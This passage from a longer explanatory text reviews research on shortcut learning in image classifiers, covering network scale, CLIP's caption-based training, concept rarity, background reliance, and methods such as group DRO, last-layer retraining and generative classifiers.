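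The experiment tested only three kinds of tool, on shortcuts that the researchers had added themselves, so it doesn't prove that unsuspected shortcuts are impossible to find. Neuhaus and colleagues found bird feeders and hundreds of other companions without suspecting any particular one beforehand. Their search worked because it was systematic and the companions were visible, so it would probably miss a camera trace or a slightly blurred background.

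## Whether more data, larger models or other training methods remove the problem

Some researchers expect larger networks trained on more images to rely less on shortcuts. Others change the training so that shortcuts no longer help the network. Both approaches have brought large gains, though several of the methods work only on shortcuts that someone has already identified.

### Larger networks

The vision transformer in *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* learned from about 4 billion pictures and has a shape bias of 87%, close to the human 96%. That figure comes from the disputed cue-conflict images. When Kim and colleagues stored the parameters of ResNets with fewer bits, shape bias on those images rose, although the networks became worse at recognising both shapes and textures. Such damage is unlikely to explain the score of the 22-billion-parameter network, because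 that network is accurate.

Its results on photographs are better evidence. All four networks in the table had further training on ImageNet and took images of the same size.

| Network | Parameters | ImageNet | ObjectNet | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 0.1 billion | 87.0% | 57.8% | 66.1% |
| ViT-L/16 | 0.3 billion | 88.6% | 65.7% | 78.7% |
| ViT-e/14 | 4 billion | 90.4% | 70.6% | 87.2% |
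| ViT-22B | 22 billion | 90.4% | 74.6% | 88.0% |

The two largest have the same accuracy on ImageNet, but ViT-22B scores 4 points higher on ObjectNet, with its odd angles and unusual backgrounds. A same-distribution test would have missed this improvement, just as it misses shortcuts. (The small networks also trained on varying amounts of data, so size alone doesn't explain the whole difference.)

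However, using a larger network doesn't change the associations in the training labels. The same researchers trained simple classifiers on top of these networks to label photographs of celebrities as "attractive" or "smiling", and measured how differently the classifiers labelled men and women. Larger networks did not reduce the difference. The researchers call this unsurprising because an accurate classifier reproduces whatever association its training labels contain. Larger networks did narrow the gap in accuracy between men and women.

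A different design doesn't solve the problem either. *Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers* (Suhail and Sethi, 2025) describes experiments that added a white patch of 4 by 4 pixels to small images, with its position depending on the category. All the networks did much worse on images without the patch, and longer training increased their reliance on it. Performance fell most for vision transformers and least for convolutional networks, but the transformers were trained from scratch on small datasets, which puts them at a disadvantage. In the experiments by Wu's group, a single altered pixel was enough to ruin both kinds of network.

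### Captions instead of labels

The announcement of the best-known model trained on captions, OpenAI's *CLIP*, counts disappointing performance outside benchmarks among the main problems of earlier vision models. CLIP consists of one network for pictures and one for text. In each training step it receives $N$ pictures with their captions and computes a similarity $s_{ij}$ between picture $i$ and caption $j$. The part of the loss that concerns the pictures is

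$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{e^{s_{ii}}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{ij}}}$$

Contrastive training on images and captions also uses the cross-entropy loss, with the captions in the batch taking the place of the labels. Any signal that picks out the right caption still lowers the loss. But "a cow on a beach" and "a cow in a meadow" are different captions, whereas both pictures would have the ImageNet-style label "cow", so training on captions may do more to make a network distinguish the animal from the place.

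In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021), Radford, Kim and colleagues trained CLIP on 400 million captioned pictures and compared it with a ResNet-101 that was equally accurate on ImageNet.

| Test | ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 76.2% |
| ImageNetV2 (the test set that Recht's group rebuilt) | 64.3% | 70.1% |
| ObjectNet | 32.6% | 72.3% |
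| Sketches of ImageNet categories | 25.2% | 60.2% |
| ImageNet-A | 2.7% | 77.1% |

The last row overstates CLIP's advantage, because Hendrycks's group chose those photographs to make ResNets fail. CLIP also leads by 40 points on ObjectNet, whose photographs were not chosen that way.

Two other results in the same paper are less encouraging. Fitting a new final layer to ImageNet's labels raised CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet by 9.2 percentage points but did not raise its average accuracy on the shifted tests, presumably because the new layer had learned signals peculiar to ImageNet. CLIP also read only 88% of the handwritten digits in MNIST correctly, fewer than a simple classifier that works directly on the pixels, because its training collection contained hardly any similar images. Radford and colleagues conclude that CLIP mostly sidesteps the problem of brittle networks by training on a collection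 they hope is large enough to include everything the model is likely to meet.

*Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) similarly reports that CLIP beat standard ImageNet models on natural shifts, such as new sources of photographs, but generally not on the benchmark's other kinds of test.

### Which part of CLIP's training helps

CLIP differs from an ImageNet classifier in its pictures, its captions, its loss and the sheer amount of data. To separate these, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, used a measure called *effective robustness*. More accurate networks usually do better on shifted tests too, so one first fits a curve $\beta$ that predicts the shifted score of ordinary ImageNet networks from their ImageNet score. The effective robustness of a new network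 $f$ is how far it lies above that curve:

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_{\text{shifted}}(f) - \beta\left(\text{acc}_{\text{ImageNet}}(f)\right)$$

Suppose ordinary networks with 75% accuracy on ImageNet score 63% on ImageNetV2. A CLIP model that scores 75% on ImageNet and 69% on ImageNetV2 would then have an effective robustness of 6 points.

Fang and colleagues then varied one factor at a time. They recovered the original titles, tags and descriptions of 463,622 ImageNet pictures from Flickr and trained some networks on these captions and others on the usual labels. At the same ImageNet accuracy, both kinds had roughly the same accuracy on shifted test sets, so captions alone had added no robustness.

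For the reverse test, they started with a network that had learned from 15 million pictures in the YFCC collection without any text. They trained it further on the 1.7 million of those pictures whose captions named exactly one ImageNet category, using that name as an ordinary label. This network scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted tests. A CLIP model trained on all the captions scored nearly the same, with 37.9% and 19.9%. Other experiments ruled out the loss and the wording of the text prompts as explanations. Earlier work had shown that randomly discarding training pictures lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness unchanged, so the amount of data is not the explanation either.

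The remaining explanation was the choice of pictures. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) supports this, since the CLIP models it compared were robust when trained on varied web collections but not when trained on ImageNet pictures with captions. But Fang's networks were much less accurate than the original CLIP, and *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) still calls the source of CLIP's robustness an open question. Fang and colleagues showed that training on YFCC pictures produces more robust networks than training on ImageNet pictures. Greater variety is the most likely reason, but they did not measure it.

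Captions may help because they make it easy to collect varied pictures that nobody has to label. If so, there is reason for optimism about more data, since the web has plenty of pictures, but the improvement would depend on what the collection covers. Grass is less useful for recognizing cows when the training pictures show cows in many places, but the collection has to include those places.

### The price of rare things

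Collections of captioned pictures contain far more of some things than of others. In *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024) listed 4,029 concepts from 27 tests and counted how often each occurs in five collections of 3 million to 400 million pictures. They counted an example only when a word search of the caption and a separate model that tagged the picture both found the concept. Requiring both mattered because in 5% to 36% of the pairs the caption and the picture had no listed concept in common.

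Across ten CLIP models, accuracy on a concept rose in a straight line with the logarithm of its count $n$:

$$\text{accuracy} \approx a + b\,\log_{10} n$$

Each tenfold increase in examples adds $b$ percentage points. If $b$ were 10, raising accuracy on a concept from 50% to 80% would take a thousand times as many pictures of it. The same pattern appeared in 24 image generators.

The formula implies that if a collection grows tenfold without changing its mix, every concept gains $b$ points, whether rare or common. A concept that is a thousand times rarer than another therefore stays $3b$ points behind it until the more common one approaches 100% and stops improving. Other web collections don't obviously help, since the counts were strongly correlated between collections, and more than two thirds of the concepts were extremely rare in all of them.

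Udandarao and colleagues tested rare concepts directly by gathering 130,000 pictures of 290 of the rarest, including eggnog, the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird. Forty CLIP models scored up to 20 points lower on these pictures than on ImageNet. But among the larger models, each extra point on ImageNet came with about 1.6 extra points on the rare concepts, so the gap narrowed as ImageNet scores rose.

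Rarity may not cause all of this. Rare concepts in these tests are often species that look much like other species, and a wormsnake would be harder to name than a dog even if both were equally common. The trend remained when the researchers removed the 50 million training pictures most similar to the tests, although accuracy dropped a good deal. It also appeared in models trained only on generated pictures, where the mix of concepts was different. These checks help, but neither holds the difficulty of a concept fixed while changing its count.

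These counts also don't show how rare leopard-print sofas are, because they cover only single concepts. Leopards and sofas are each common on the web, but the combination is rare.

### Polar bears on grass and dogs with five legs

Researchers designed the tests on which CLIP did so well with ImageNet classifiers in mind. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) built a test for CLIP, called CounterAnimal. They sorted real photographs of each kind of animal by background and compared CLIP's accuracy in a common setting with its accuracy in an unusual but plausible one. One CLIP model recognised about 98% of polar bears on snow but 71% of those on grass.

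Larger CLIP models and more carefully filtered training pictures reduced the drops in accuracy when the background changed, but adding more pictures did not do so reliably. ImageNet classifiers often lost less accuracy than CLIP models did, but the researchers had picked backgrounds on which a CLIP model did badly, so the comparison doesn't show that CLIP relies on backgrounds more than older networks do. The drops do show that CLIP still relied on backgrounds such as snow after training on 400 million captioned pictures.

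Models that answer questions about pictures can take a further shortcut by recognising the subject and giving the answer that is usually true of it. Vo and colleagues (2025) altered pictures of familiar things, giving a dog a fifth leg or the Adidas logo a fourth stripe, and asked five leading models of the time, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, to count features such as the legs or stripes. The models counted correctly in the unaltered pictures but averaged 17% accuracy on the altered ones, across seven kinds of subject. About three quarters of the wrong answers were the usual number. Removing the background raised accuracy by 21 percentage points, which suggests that the surroundings helped trigger the memorised answer.

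Someone who glances at a five-legged dog may well miss the extra leg too, but the models had no time limit and were told directly to count. Newer models have since replaced those tested in the spring of 2025, so these figures are a poor guide to current accuracy. *AdaLoop* (2026) gave GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 puzzles that involve some counting, but it did not test this shortcut.

A large model can also be less accurate than a small one trained on images with the shortcut removed. Şirin and colleagues found that general-purpose models such as CLIP and DINOv2, and even models made for tissue slides, can rely on the same broad changes in brightness that their small networks had used as a shortcut. Some large models avoided the problem, but they needed a lot of computing and were sometimes much less accurate than a small network trained from scratch on images without those brightness changes.

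### Training for the worst group

Removing a component works if the shortcut is confined to one part of the signal. For backgrounds and other visible things that tend to appear with the object, researchers more often sort the training images into groups and change how much each group counts in training.

In the standard version of Waterbirds, the bird collection with pasted backgrounds, the groups are very uneven:

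| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbird | 3,498 pictures | 184 |
| Waterbird | 56 | 1,057 |

A classifier that used only the background would label 95% of these training pictures correctly and get every picture in the two small groups wrong. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, and the 56 waterbirds on land contribute very little to it.

*Group DRO*, short for group distributionally robust optimisation, minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst:

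$$\min_\theta \; \max_{g} \; L_g(\theta)$$

Here $L_g$ is the average loss in group $g$. Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, who introduced the method for deep networks in 2019, put it into practice by giving each group a weight $q_g$ and repeating these steps:

1. Measure the loss of the current network on each group.
2. Multiply each group's weight by $e^{\gamma L_g}$, where $\gamma$ sets how fast the weights change, and rescale the weights so that they sum to one. Groups with a high loss gain weight.
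3. Take a gradient step on the weighted loss, $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta \sum_g q_g \nabla L_g(\theta)$.

If the network relies on the background, its loss on waterbirds on land is high, so their weight grows, and soon most of the gradient comes from pictures in which the background is associated with the wrong label.

However, a large network can memorise all 56 pictures. Every group's loss is then near zero, so the loss no longer distinguishes the worst group from the best. In Sagawa's experiments, a normally trained ResNet-50 got 97% of test pictures right on average but only 60% in its worst group. Group DRO raised the 60% to 77%, and to 85% when the researchers also penalised large weights heavily enough to prevent memorising. The same penalty with ordinary training lowered the worst group's accuracy to 21%. Group DRO therefore needs both the group labels and a limit on how much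 the network can memorise.

### Retraining only the last layer

Sagawa's method changes the whole network, on the assumption that a network with a shortcut has to learn to see the bird. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) found that it often sees the bird already. Their method is much simpler:

1. Train a network in the ordinary way, shortcut included.
2. Freeze everything except the last layer, which turns the network's description $\phi(x)$ of a picture into scores.
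3. Collect a small set of pictures in which every group is equally common, so that the background no longer predicts the bird.
4. Fit a new last layer to this set.

The table gives average accuracy and accuracy in the worst group. For the celebrity photographs, the task is to recognise blond hair, and the worst group is blond men, who are rare in the training pictures.

| Method | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | Blond hair, average | Blond hair, worst group |
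|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 98.1% | 74.9% | 95.3% | 46.9% |
| Group DRO | 93.5% | 91.4% | 92.9% | 88.9% |
| New last layer | 94.2% | 92.9% | 91.3% | 88.3% |

A new last layer can only reweight what is already in $\phi(x)$. If $\phi(x)$ had contained only land and water, no choice of weights would have reached 92.9%. The network had therefore computed features of the bird but given them too little weight.

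This qualifies the conclusion drawn from gradient starvation. A network can learn a harder signal even when an easy one keeps the network from using it. Park's experiments with frozen networks fit this well, since accuracy depended heavily on the images used to train the new last layer.

But the networks in these experiments had usually trained on ImageNet first, which contains dozens of kinds of bird, so the useful features may have come from there. Where the shortcut never fails, or the core feature is very hard to learn, a network may not learn the core feature at all. For instance, a new last layer is unlikely to enable a standard ResNet-50 to put an animal together from rearranged patches, because the network's features for shuffled and unshuffled animals are so similar. Both successful methods also lower average accuracy by a few points, so a developer who judged them on test images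 from the same distribution as the training data would reject them.

### Classifiers that must account for the whole picture

Ordinary training goes quiet once the labels are right. *Generative classifiers* avoid this by learning what pictures of each label look like. To classify a picture $x$, they ask under which label it would have been most likely:

$$p(k \mid x) = \frac{p(x \mid k)\,p(k)}{\sum_j p(x \mid j)\,p(j)}$$

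Training aims to make $p(x \mid k)$ high for real pictures of label $k$. A model that had learned everything about grass would still give pictures of cows on grass a low probability, because it could not predict the part showing the cow. Learning about grass therefore still leaves error that the model can reduce by learning the cow's shape.

Modern versions use diffusion models, which are image generators that learn to remove noise. The classifier adds random noise to the picture, has the generator predict that noise given each candidate label in turn, and chooses the label with the smallest error, averaged over many amounts of noise.

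A small calculation shows how this changes the weighing of evidence. Suppose that features are independent once the label is known, and that feature $j$ has the average $y\mu_j$ and the spread $\sigma_j$. The evidence for $y = +1$ over $y = -1$ is then

$$\log\frac{p(x \mid +1)}{p(x \mid -1)} = \sum_j \frac{2\mu_j x_j}{\sigma_j^2}$$

with both labels equally common. Making grass four times as large multiplies $\mu_j$, $\sigma_j$ and $x_j$ by four, and its term stays the same. Only predictivity counts. If grass indicates the label 90% of the time and shape 99% of the time, a typical cow gets 3.3 from grass and 10.8 from shape. A cow on the beach scores $10.8 - 3.3 = 7.5$, and the classifier calls it a cow with more than 99.9% confidence. In the earlier worked example, an ordinary classifier with the same amplitudes had got the beach wrong with 97% confidence. (The two cases are not strictly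 comparable, because grass and shape never disagreed in that training set, and an ordinary linear classifier can also find the right weights when the classes overlap.)

*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (Li, Kumar and Pathak, 2025) tests generative classifiers on five standard collections of images and text with known shifts, and reports the best results so far. The classifiers needed no group labels and no knowledge of the shortcut. These results agree with the very high shape bias found in Imagen and other generators, though the usual doubts about cue-conflict images apply to that finding.

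The approach has drawbacks. A classifier with 1,000 labels has to run the generator many times for each label, unless it first discards the unlikely ones. The calculation above also assumed that the features are independent. A lawn fills tens of thousands of pixels, and a generator that treated neighbouring patches of grass as separate pieces of evidence would count the same lawn many times. And if every training picture of a cow includes grass, even a perfect generative model would learn grass as part of what pictures of cows look like.

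### Whether removing one shortcut strengthens others

Unlike Waterbirds, which has one shortcut, photographs have many. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023) made pictures of city and country cars with two shortcuts, the background and a second object beside the car. Each matched the type of car 95% of the time. An ordinarily trained network lost about 15 points of accuracy when the background was misleading, about 11 when the object was, and about 69 when both were. A developer who tested one shortcut at a time would have greatly underestimated the possible loss of accuracy.

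Methods that suppressed only one of the two shortcuts tended to make the network rely more on the other. Likewise, some changes to the training pictures made ImageNet classifiers rely less on one cue but more on another. These classifiers also used a previously unknown shortcut, a faint watermark with Chinese characters on many pictures of cartons.

Stojnić and colleagues point out that their results contradict this, since correcting a network for one camera trace had weakened others too.

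The arithmetic of training explains the result with the cars. Suppose the cow example also has a fence with an amplitude of 2, alongside grass with 4 and shape with 1. Contributions grow with the square of the amplitude, so at a total margin of 4, grass supplies 3.05, the fence 0.76 and shape 0.19. If the grass is removed from every training picture, the fence supplies 3.2 and shape 0.8 at the same margin. Shape, the core feature, contributes more than before, but the fence's contribution has grown by more, and the classifier still mislabels an unfenced cow on a beach with 92% confidence.

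Camera traces are different because they seem to share a source. JPEG compression, resizing and the camera's own processing all leave traces in an image's finest detail. In Stojnić's networks, the early layers picked up these traces however the networks were trained. A network trained on ordinary ImageNet mostly discarded them in its later layers, but one trained on images whose JPEG settings were strongly linked to their labels kept them, along with the traces of resizing. A correction that suppresses fine detail removes all of these signals together.

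On this reading, both results are right, because removing a shortcut weakens others that depend on the same part of the signal and strengthens independent ones that compete with it. Şirin's experiments include an example of each. With the broad components removed, networks did up to 40% better in artificial fog, which mainly alters those components. On blurred pictures, some networks did better, but others did worse because they had come to rely on the fine detail that blurring destroys. Nobody has tested this explanation by removing one shortcut from each family in the same network.

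### What somebody has to know beforehand

Group DRO can reduce a classifier's errors on images of waterbirds on land only because someone noticed the backgrounds and labelled them. The other methods differ in how much of this labelling they need.

| Method | What the developer must know or have |
|---|---|
| Group DRO | The shortcut, and a group label for every training picture |
| New last layer | The shortcut, and a smaller balanced set with group labels |
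| Removing part of the signal | Which part carries the shortcut |
| Corrective layer for camera traces | One trace of the right family |
| More varied pictures | No particular shortcut, but pictures in which it fails |
| Generative classifier | No particular shortcut, but pictures in which it fails |

Naming every shortcut soon becomes impractical. Two labels and one shortcut that is present or absent give four groups of pictures, but ten such shortcuts give 2,048. The groups that matter most, where several shortcuts fail together, often have no training pictures. If three independent shortcuts each fail in 5% of pictures, all three fail together in one picture in 8,000. An ImageNet category has about 1,200 training pictures, so it would usually contain no such picture. Neuhaus's group found 322 shortcuts in ImageNet while looking only for visible ones.

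Some methods try to work without group labels by using the network's mistakes to find the neglected groups. *Just Train Twice*, which Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues proposed in 2021, trains a network briefly, collects the training pictures it gets wrong, and trains a second network in which those pictures count for more. In Waterbirds the mistakes are mostly birds on the wrong background, so this has much the same effect as training with group labels. The method fails when the shortcut has no exceptions in the training set, because the first network then makes no mistakes that reveal it. Liu and colleagues chose the method's settings, such as how long to train the first network and how much extra weight to give its mistakes, by accuracy in the worst group of a small set with group labels. Somebody had to know about the backgrounds to label that set.
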